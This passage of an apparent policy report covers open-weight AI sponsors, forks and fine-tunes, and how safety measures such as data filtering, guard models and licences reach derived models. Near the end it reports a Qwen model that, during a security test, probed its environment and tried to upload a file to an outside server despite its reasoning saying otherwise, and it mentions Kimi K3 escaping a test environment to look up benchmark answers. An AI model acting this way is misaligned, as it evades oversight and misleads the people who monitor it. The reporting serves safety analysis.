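Such terms allow less than Moonshot used to, but they may also be why it can keep publishing its best models. In the worked example, income from hosts raised the value of a release from −70 to 20. Buoyant made a similar trade with Linkerd's stable builds. It is too early to say whether the trade will work for Moonshot, because no company had reported significant income from the licences when 虎嗅网 compared them in August.

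Other Chinese sponsors have made different choices. MiniMax banned all commercial use of M2.7 but relaxed the terms for M3, which requires an agreement only above $20 million in revenue. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro but raised its peak-hour API prices by 350%. Zhipu also kept the MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, and its API use grew even after a large price rise early in the year. Because some sponsors kept or loosened their licence terms in 2026, a user who finds K3's licence unacceptable can choose another strong model.

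### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. The following year it withheld the weights of GPT-2, citing concerns that included people using it to produce offensive text or large volumes of spam, but released them nine months later. Since GPT-3 in 2020 it has kept its main models closed and sold access to them, though in August 2025 it published gpt-oss, a set of open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 license.

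Safety was a plausible reason for OpenAI's caution about GPT-2, since the company had little to sell at the time. With later models, safety is harder to separate from commercial reasons, because a more capable model is both more dangerous in the wrong hands and more valuable to sell. A company worried about misuse would often make the same decision as one worried about revenue. RedMonk emphasises revenue, while companies with closed models emphasise the risks of public weights.

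Timing might help distinguish commercial motives from safety motives. A company that closes a model mainly to protect its sales should be willing to publish the weights once it has something better to sell, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2. But a company worried about misuse might do the same once other open models have caught up, because its release would then give attackers little they did not already have. A clearer sign of a safety motive would be a company keeping an old model closed when it no longer earned money from it and no equally dangerous model was available elsewhere.

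### Whether a closed flagship counts as withdrawal

Many sponsors now keep their best model and publish smaller or older ones. This is a withdrawal only if the company used to release more, so the same arrangement can be a retreat for one sponsor and an advance for another:

| Company | Earlier practice | Practice in 2026 | Withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Best models closed, smaller ones open | The same | No |
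| OpenAI | Main models closed from 2020 | Flagships closed, gpt-oss open | No, it releases more than before |
| Meta | Main Llama models open, except Behemoth | Muse Wonder closed, weaker Muse models open | Yes, at the top |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8-Max open after a delay | Qwen4-Max closed | Yes, unless the weights follow |
| Moonshot | K2 open | K3 open with a charge for large hosts | Only in the licence |

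The label can mislead, as Meta's case shows. Meta's best public model in October 2026 was far more capable than any Llama, so users had gained in absolute terms. But they had lost access to Meta's best work. That loss matters most to people who want to study or defend against the newest capabilities, and it doesn't affect someone who runs a small model on a laptop.

But even that person now depends on a closed model. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from the closed Muse Spark, which means it trained the small model on the larger one's output. Google also distills its open Gemma models from the closed Gemini. Outsiders who have only the small model cannot repeat the process to make the next one, and many companies' terms forbid them to train on the larger model's output. A sponsor with a closed flagship and open small models can therefore supply its users for years without making them any more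 able to replace it.

### How free sponsors are to decide

The companies set the terms in these cases, and users had no say. The main exception is the LLaMA leak, when an outsider made Meta's weights public before Meta had chosen to. Companies' stated intentions only roughly predicted what they did. Meta opened a later version of Muse Spark, as it had hoped to in April, but it took longer than promised and attached conditions that mean the model is not open source.

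Sponsors face outside pressure. Rivals with good open models make it less profitable to stay closed, large cloud providers can refuse to share revenue with sponsors, and governments may interfere, as when White House officials raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models in July 2026. These pressures influence a sponsor's decision but give users no right to the next model.

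Contracts between sponsors and hosts come closest to a commitment, but the commitment is limited. Together AI, which runs open models for customers, announced a partnership with Moonshot in July and expected to offer Moonshot's future open-weight models as well as K3. As 腾讯科技 describes it, the announcement doesn't oblige Moonshot to release anything.

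## What users can carry on with after a sponsor leaves

When a sponsor stops releasing models, users keep the weights they have already downloaded, but these give them much less to build on than the source code that the developers of Valkey and OpenTofu started with.

### What a copy preserves

Someone with a stored copy of a language model can run it for as long as they have suitable hardware. They can also fine-tune it, compress it, merge it with another model or examine its internal workings. But they don't have the training data, the full training recipe or the team that made hundreds of small decisions during training, and they have no right to any later models the sponsor builds.

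The value of a copy depends on whether its owner can run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Stanford HAI. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a cheap disk but not in the memory of an ordinary computer. Most people download much smaller models. Longpre and colleagues found that the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, though a few very large models raised the average to 20.8 billion. Users of the largest models mostly rely on hosting companies, but several hosts can run the same model, so no single host can cut everyone off.

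Users of a closed model have no copy to keep using if the company withdraws it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that both models would go offline for every customer. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did this because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

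The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and general access returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the settlement "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The practical damage was probably modest, since few customers can have built much on three-day-old models, and Anthropic's other models kept running. But customers got back a slightly different Fable 5 and couldn't choose to keep the earlier version. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding.

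If the weights had been public, the government could have ordered Anthropic to stop distributing them, ordered American hosts to take them down, and made it illegal to use them. But people who already had copies could still have run them, especially in other countries.

Companies also retire closed models for good. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third used at least one version that was unavailable by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every such model was gone, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. Researchers who use open-weight models can avoid this problem if someone keeps the exact model file. Even then, Dong and colleagues point out, researchers may be unable to reproduce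 the model itself because its training data and code are secret.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its removal

Copies can keep a model in use even after its publisher deletes it. In August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version of the image generator, from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION, a public index of online pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. One of the researchers, David Thiel, wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn, but Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

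By 7 September a community account had put a copy on the same site, Hugging Face, where its page showed 2.36 million downloads in November 2025. Longpre and colleagues ranked models whose pages were less than a year old in August 2025, and the copy came second to DeepSeek-R1, with 2.4% of downloads. An archive copy had another 1.1%. Their filter for old models did not remove the community copy, because its page was new.

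The main problem for users was a broken link. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked on Hugging Face's forum for access to the missing page, and another user replied with a link to the community copy.

Re-hosting worked very well for people who relied on the model, but it defeated those who wanted it gone for safety reasons. Users have also re-hosted more plainly harmful models. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people's appearance, users organised to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

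The community account has archived Stable Diffusion 1.5 but has not kept developing it, as the maintainers of a fork would. More than a year after the upload, the model's page still listed September 2024 as the date of the last update.

### Whether a fine-tuned model is a fork

A derivative becomes a fork when its developers keep training it and release further versions, whatever the original sponsor does. Most fine-tuned models don't meet that standard, because someone trains an adapter, uploads it and stops working on it. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people maintaining models on Hugging Face mostly manage output data and descriptions, and that later in a model's life they change its weights less often relative to its documentation and settings. Qwen's many derivatives therefore probably include very few forks.

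Llama's users had good reason to want such a fork when Meta's open releases stopped. Interconnects observed that Meta was neither updating nor supporting the Llama models, yet they were still the most downloaded Western ones. So existing copies stayed useful, but most developers starting new work chose Qwen and so relied on another sponsor. A successor from Meta appeared in August 2026 because Meta itself had returned to open releases. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'.

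The software forks had legal rights to the code, people who understood it or could learn it, and employers willing to pay. For a model, the legal rights are often the easiest of these to obtain, since many popular models have permissive licences. But according to *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), Llama 4's licence requires anyone who distributes a model made from Llama 4 to begin the new model's name with "Llama", and products must display the words "Built with Llama". An independent successor to Llama 4 would therefore have to keep the departed sponsor's branding, whereas the founders of software forks had to give up the original name.

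Knowledge and money are harder to come by, but two companies have had enough of both to build strong models on someone else's base.

### Cursor and Prime Intellect

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, built its coding model Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pre-training the model on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks in realistic Cursor sessions and the training reinforces whatever worked.

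| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's gain over Kimi is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which is the test most like the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software, Composer 2 barely beats the score Moonshot reports for the original Kimi model. Cursor produced an excellent specialized model, but these results don't show that it improved Kimi in general.

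Many users may need only a specialized model. The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* argues that Cursor needs a model that solves developers' problems quickly and cheaply, not a general-purpose one. Similarly, a hospital software firm might need only a model that writes discharge summaries.

Prime Intellect, a start-up, provides stronger evidence that outsiders can keep up with a sponsor. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model of the same name from the base version of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, which Zhipu had published alongside the finished model. INTELLECT-3 beat Zhipu's finished version by 8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It scored 90.8% and 88.0% on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, matching Zhipu's next-generation GLM-4.6, which has more than three times as many parameters.

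So an outside group caught up with a sponsor's next model, at least in competition mathematics. Refuting the premise that forks can't replace new releases would require keeping pace across a range of tasks for more than one release cycle, and this result falls well short of that. Zhipu has since moved on to GLM-5. SpaceDaily reports that it has 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion in the main GLM-4.5 model, and that Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens.

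The INTELLECT-3 team was able to train Zhipu's GLM further without having built it. Its 22 listed authors used general training methods and published their own code and recipe. But knowing something about the original recipe helps. Senghaas and colleagues note that if a developer pre-trained a model with the Muon algorithm, further training works best with Muon too. Outsiders can follow that advice only if they know which algorithm the developer used. The team also benefited from Zhipu's decision to publish the base version. If Zhipu had released only the finished model, the team would have had to work around its post-training.

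Both companies built on models whose sponsors were still active. After reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor's access to the model was part of "an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Zhipu was still releasing new models. If either outside company had fallen behind, it could have started again from a newer base model. It would lose that option if its sponsor left and nobody else published a comparable model.

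Cursor paid for the work for much the same reason that cloud companies paid for software forks. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor relies on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their products. A model of its own gives it more control over its prices. Cursor later wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and was turning to SpaceX for access to xAI's Colossus computing centre, so it now needed another large company for hardware, though it had reduced its dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI.

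### The cost of an update

A standard rule of thumb for the arithmetic in a training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it reads. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token. Some large models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those are counted.

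Suppose a sponsor trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and then left. Its users want to continue training on 500 billion newer tokens. The original run and the update take:

- 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (0.5 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²² operations

The update takes one thirtieth of the original computing. The next table shows how long that would take and what it would cost, with GLM-5's pre-training for comparison. The estimates are based on 512 Nvidia H200 chips, the most that Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning. Each chip is assumed to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2.50 an hour.

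| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to the old model | 8 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.4 | $42,000 |
| Original model from scratch | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 41 | $1.25 million |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 387 | $12 million |

These costs cover a single successful run. They exclude failed experiments, data, salaries and post-training, which are a large part of why a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Still, a university department or a group of small firms could afford $42,000.

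For that money they would get a model that covers recent events, newer programming libraries or a language the sponsor had neglected. It would still have 8 billion parameters and the same basic design. The sponsor of a newer family can choose a larger network, a better architecture and a different mix of data from the start. GLM-5's pre-training took about 285 times as much computing as the update, and 500 billion tokens, however well chosen, are unlikely to make up for that across a wide range of tasks.

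Further training can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, because fitting the new text disturbs what it learned before. A common precaution is to mix some of the original training data into the new data. Users who don't have the original data must find a substitute, and they can't be sure what it leaves out.

Serious further training takes far more computing than the update in this example. According to The Decoder, a Cursor employee said that about a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training came from Moonshot's Kimi and that Cursor did the rest. If this refers to computing, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had, compared with one thirtieth in the example. That probably helps explain why Composer 2 is so good at coding and why Cursor needed more hardware.

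The premise that a fork of a sponsor's last model can't replace its next one therefore holds best for large, general-purpose models. It is weaker for specialized models like Composer 2. It may hardly matter for small models, since a well-funded group could train a new one for $1.25 million instead of forking an old one. That group would need good training data more than the old weights.

### What users could rebuild with the data

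Training data has become harder to get. Longpre and colleagues' annotators checked whether developers of the most popular models on Hugging Face had disclosed their training data and made it available. Models with available data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025. The share for models whose developers disclosed nothing about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

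These numbers may overstate how secretive developers have become, because they count downloads and so also change when people switch to different kinds of model. Before 2023, most downloads were of small models for searching and sorting text, which usually came with documented data. Text generators have since become more popular, and their sponsors have stronger commercial reasons for secrecy. Either way, users are less likely to have the data behind the models they now use.

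Without the original training data, users can't repeat the training with one thing changed. If a source in the data turns out to contain private medical records, users can train the model not to output them, but they can't retrain it from scratch without those records. They also can't train a larger model on the same data.

Even partial disclosure can help a lot, as it did with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images from LAION's public index. Because the index was public, outsiders could find links to abuse images in it. LAION took it down and, eight months later, released a version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed. Anyone with enough computing power could train a new image generator from the cleaned index, but some of the images will disappear over time because the index only links to pictures on other people's websites.

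Fully open families such as OLMo and Apertus are the closest equivalent to software that outsiders can fork. Their developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, so another group could remove a dataset, change the architecture or train a larger version. Stanford HAI supports the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires developers to provide the code, the tools, and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it. Landay argues that anything less rules out whole lines of research, such as studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions.

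Full openness doesn't remove the cost of computing, and OLMo and Apertus also depend on funders. If the Allen Institute stopped work on OLMo, a university could start from the data and code, much as OpenTofu's developers started from Terraform's source. But OpenTofu's developers could change a line and build a working program in minutes at almost no cost, while a university that changed OLMo's training data would have to pay for a new training run to see the result.

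## How safety practice spreads from sponsors to derived models

Outsiders can rarely retrain a model from the beginning, so they start with whatever its sponsor put in or left out. More than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen therefore began with Alibaba's decisions about safety. If the fourth premise is right, those decisions should still be visible in the derivatives. Whether they are depends on how a sponsor's practice reaches other people's models, and there are five main channels:

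- The sponsor can filter dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse harmful requests, which builds safety into the weights.
- It can publish guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other models, or test suites that other developers can run.
- It can publish its evaluations and say how dangerous a model may be before the company withholds the weights.
- It can forbid certain uses in the licence and require anyone who passes the model on to do the same.
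- Other sponsors can imitate its methods.

Only safety measures in the weights reach a derived model without any effort by its maker. Other measures depend on someone installing a guard model, rerunning a test or reading a licence.

### What sponsors did in 2025 and 2026

Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

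Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real programs, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
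|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it prevented only about a sixth (9.5 points) of the 57.2-point gain over K3 that the model would otherwise have made. The released model is still far better at attacking software than any model Moonshot had released before.

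The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot did not train K3.1 Pro from scratch. The launch post on the Kimi website describes it as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training presumably stayed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it. It also reports that filtering training data seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well against narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is difficult to filter out because defenders and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills as attackers.

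Alibaba made a similar change in Qwen4-Max. Stan reports that the company kept training data for defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing flaws, and removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But because Alibaba kept the weights closed, derived models inherit none of this unless the company later publishes the model or uses it to train smaller open ones.

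Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. Meta can put filters around a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't make other people who run the model use them. PyTorch explains that the extra training should make the model harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". The training seems to have reduced the model's capabilities only slightly. Lambert estimates a drop of about one point on an index that combines many capability tests, although some observers suspected that the safety training had broken the model. Meta also announced that the model had met the company's own release thresholds for the most severe risks. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report later.

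OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how the company trained a copy to perform malicious tasks and measured how dangerous it became. This is a more realistic test for open weights than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful requests, because an attacker can change the model too. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it.

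### Common practice or common pressure

Sponsors in these cases may be taking precautions because others in the field expect them to, which would mean that a norm is spreading. They could also be responding separately to regulators, journalists and bad publicity. The difference matters because a company that acts only under scrutiny may stop when people lose interest.

Moonshot's and Alibaba's similar approaches are the best evidence for a norm. Both companies tried to separate attack skills from useful coding skills, and they announced this 24 days apart. But Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max only 19 days after Moonshot's announcement, so it had little time to copy a change in training data, though it could still have altered the last stages of training.

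Common pressure is a simpler explanation. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot also had its own reasons to be careful, since Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

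Stan links Alibaba's changes to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including a report by the Canadian AI company Cohere on 26 October. That report probably came too late to affect the data much, because the preview opened 16 days later. It also concerned an unexplained attempt to upload a file rather than skill at hacking.

Other developers did not immediately adopt OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, and according to Özcan and colleagues, neither presented comparable evaluations. The same researchers had found uneven practice before gpt-oss came out. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but none for testing dangerous capabilities. Meta had a safety framework but published no assessment of Llama 4 against it.

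Meta has since improved, at least by its own earlier standard, because it reported on Muse Spark Open's thresholds. Still, Meta itself wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and decided that the model had passed. A sponsor that took a burdensome precaution without recent bad publicity or a pending law would be better evidence of a norm. It would also be a good sign if other companies published scores with and without data removal, as Moonshot did. DeepSeek's scores would be interesting because its model did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test.

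Sponsors can also become less cautious by imitating each other. Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing models. Under such rules, the permitted level of danger rises whenever anyone releases a stronger model. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash only because of the data removal. Another sponsor can now cite both models to argue that its own release adds little risk.

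Some researchers want binding standards partly because a fixed threshold would not move in this way. Without such standards, Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### What survives in the weights

If a hospital downloads a model and fine-tunes it on radiology reports, its version starts with the refusals the sponsor trained into the model and any gaps the sponsor left in the training data. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. The hospital might not notice, because standard evaluations often fail to detect the change.

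Some developers remove safeguards on purpose. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models modified in this way, and gpt-oss alone had hundreds of such versions by the time Özcan and colleagues wrote their article. These models are a small minority of all derivatives, but their number is a poor measure of how many people use them, because one popular version is enough for everyone who wants a model without safeguards.

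Gaps in knowledge should last longer than refusals, since a model can't easily reveal something it never learned. Casper and colleagues cite recent studies in which filtering training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but they also cite one in which a form of filtering failed on gpt-oss. It is hard to tell why the results differ because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering.

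Filtering data takes little compute if a sponsor builds it into pre-training. One method described by Casper and colleagues used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Mistakes are expensive because a sponsor may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter has failed. Data filtering depends on the sponsor more than any other safety method does, because makers of derived models do not do the pre-training themselves.

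### What happens to test results, licences and model cards

A sponsor's test results apply to the exact weights it tested and are only indirect evidence about models fine-tuned from them. Meta's PyTorch team supported fine-tuning of Muse Spark Open from the day of its release, so people could start making derivatives before Meta had finished publishing its evaluations of the original.

Public test suites are more useful to developers of derived models, because they can run the tests on their own versions. Moonshot's hacking test is internal, so a company that fine-tunes K3.1 Pro can't repeat it. A suite can also come from someone other than the model's sponsor. Cohere, for example, found its problem with Qwen by running a Microsoft benchmark.

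Licences have the widest reach on paper, since terms like those of Muse Spark Open cover every derivative, but sponsors have trouble enforcing them. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly forbade it. Most of the top models have permissive licences, which contain no use policy for derivatives to inherit.

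Licence restrictions also tend to loosen as people build new models from existing ones. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in 2025 and compared derivatives with their parent models. Licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, often in violation of the original licence. Model cards became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

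A sponsor might warn in its model card that nobody has tested the model on medical questions, and forbid medical use in the licence. A volunteer might then fine-tune the model, fill in a template that omits the warning, and label the result Apache 2.0. A clinic that finds the volunteer's version would see neither the warning nor the ban. The volunteer can't grant rights they never had, so the clinic could breach the sponsor's licence without knowing it.

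Even an accurate licence label may not help users much. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under its own community licence, which Hugging Face lists only as "other", according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Users have to find and read the full licence to learn what it forbids.

### Guard models and their upkeep

A guard model checks requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user, for harmful content. Meta released one of the first widely used guard models, Llama Guard, in December 2023. It is a Llama model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe and to identify the type of harm.

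Because a guard is separate from the main model, a developer can put Llama Guard in front of a Qwen or Mistral model and replace the guard later without retraining anything else. This protects the public when the developer wants the product to be safe but, as Casper and colleagues note, it does nothing about people who run the main model themselves and leave the guard off.

Guard models need maintenance. One trained on chat conversations may not flag a dangerous command from an AI agent, or a harmful request in a language that was rare in its training data. An outdated guard still labels text as safe or unsafe, so its users get no obvious sign that it has started to miss harmful content.

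Meta released Llama Guard 4 in late April 2025, a few weeks after the first Llama 4 models. It is unclear whether Meta still maintains it. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention Llama Guard, and the passage of the model card that Lambert quotes only recommends adding "guardrails suited to the specific use case". Interconnects observed that Meta had stopped updating and supporting the Llama models, from which it made Llama Guard. A developer relying on Llama Guard would be unwise to count on another version.

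Losing a guard model would be less serious than losing a base model. Google, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published guards (ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard), and a developer could switch to one of these and rerun its tests without changing the main model. Developers therefore depend less on any single sponsor for guards than for base models, though they would still be choosing mostly among the same few companies.

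### Why a shared base makes faults coincide

A derivative can inherit faults in the same way as safeguards. The fault might be a security weakness in the code the model writes, a false belief about drug doses, or a strange response to certain inputs. Suppose ten products each have a 5% chance of such a fault. In one case, every product has a different base model and the faults are independent. In the other, all ten share one base and always inherit its fault:

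| | Ten separate bases | One shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty products | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is faulty | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are faulty | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The average number of faulty products is the same whether the ten products share a base model or use separate ones, because each has a 5% chance of being faulty either way. But the chance that all ten are faulty is about 1 in 10 trillion with separate bases and 5% with a shared base, because a single fault in the shared base affects every product.

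When products share a base model, it is less likely that any of them will fail, but a flaw in the base affects them all. Shared flaws are worse when the products are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. A hospital that has two AI systems check the same prescription gains little if both inherited the same factual error from one base model.

The ecosystem is somewhere between these extremes. Suppose seven of the ten products share a base and the other three each have an independent one. That is close to Qwen's 69% share of new language-model derivatives in February 2026. The chance that at least seven products are faulty is still 5%, compared with about one in twelve million if all ten had independent bases.

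Base models from different sponsors are never fully independent, because the sponsors train on many of the same web pages and sometimes on the output of one another's models. Two image generators trained on LAION's index, for instance, could share a fault even if different companies made them. Further training may also remove a fault from a derived model or add a new one. Both effects reduce the difference between sharing one base and using several, but a shared base still makes widespread failure far more likely than the number of separate products would suggest.

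### The Qwen model that tried to upload a file

On 26 October 2026, Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test. This may be an example of such a fault.

Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on CTI-REALM, Microsoft's benchmark for AI agents that do the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule for detecting a certain kind of malicious download. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model instead listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the computer had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short placeholder text to Alibaba Cloud, just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the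 test environment had no outside connection.

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Even so, the company calculated that a service with ten million agent actions a week could see about 100 such attempts, as 林 (2026) reports in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the measured rate was below one in 100,000.

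Cohere could not tell whether the upload was deliberate or a behavior left over from training. Outside researchers thought the second was more likely. Alibaba may, for example, have trained the model on tasks in which programs saved test files to the company's own storage, although nobody has confirmed this. The upload was also a harmless placeholder, which a spy would have little reason to send.

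Outsiders can't check the training data to find out. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, scores Alibaba 0 for explaining how it acquires data. KIberblick reported on 27 October that Alibaba had not answered questions from two news outlets. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) points out that Cohere is a rival. Cohere sells models to businesses and governments, so it benefits if they distrust free Chinese ones. That is a reason to want another group to repeat the result, though Cohere did publish the details that make its finding look less alarming.

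Qwen3.8-Flash-Next already had more than three million downloads, along with many quantized versions and coding variants. Cohere's finding concerns the original model, so it's unclear whether these derivatives behave the same way. Quantized versions are the most likely to, because they are the same model at lower precision.

Few developers could find out by ordinary testing. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n calls is:

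1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

A developer who tests a derivative with 1,000 calls has about a 1% chance of seeing the behavior. A 95% chance would take around 300,000 calls, and somebody would still have to notice the call in which it happened. Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't be enough, because it contained no hint of what the model was about to do. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, found the lack of any hint the most disturbing part.

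### Why a fix may never arrive

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version on its own servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have published better weights, but the copies already downloaded would have kept running.

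Derivatives are harder still to fix. When researchers found the flaw that Redis and Valkey shared, Valkey's maintainers could correct a small part of the code and release a new version the same day. A model's sponsor has to change the weights, and the correction then has to pass through several hands. If Alibaba published a corrected Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it would reach the users of a derivative only after these steps:

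1. The derivative's maker hears about the problem and decides that it matters.
2. The maker fine-tunes the corrected weights again, or checks that an existing adapter still works with them.
3. Repackagers convert the new version, and hosting companies install it.
4. Users replace the copies on their own computers.

If each of the four steps happened in 70% of cases, only about 24% of users would get the fix. The 70% is a made-up figure, but a fix can easily fail to reach users because many makers of derived models are hobbyists who have stopped working on them. Alibaba couldn't warn all the makers, because some never named Qwen as their base. The correction might also be lost in the second round of fine-tuning, and the fault is so rare that checking for it would take hundreds of thousands of test calls.

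People who run the model can protect themselves against this fault without waiting for Alibaba. 林 passes on advice from the software security group OWASP to limit what an AI agent may do and let it connect only to approved addresses. A computer that can't reach the Beijing server can't send it anything, whichever version of the model it runs. Blocking connections would not help if the model had inherited false information about drug doses, because the harm would come from the answer the user asked for.

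## How far independent safety research depends on corporate models

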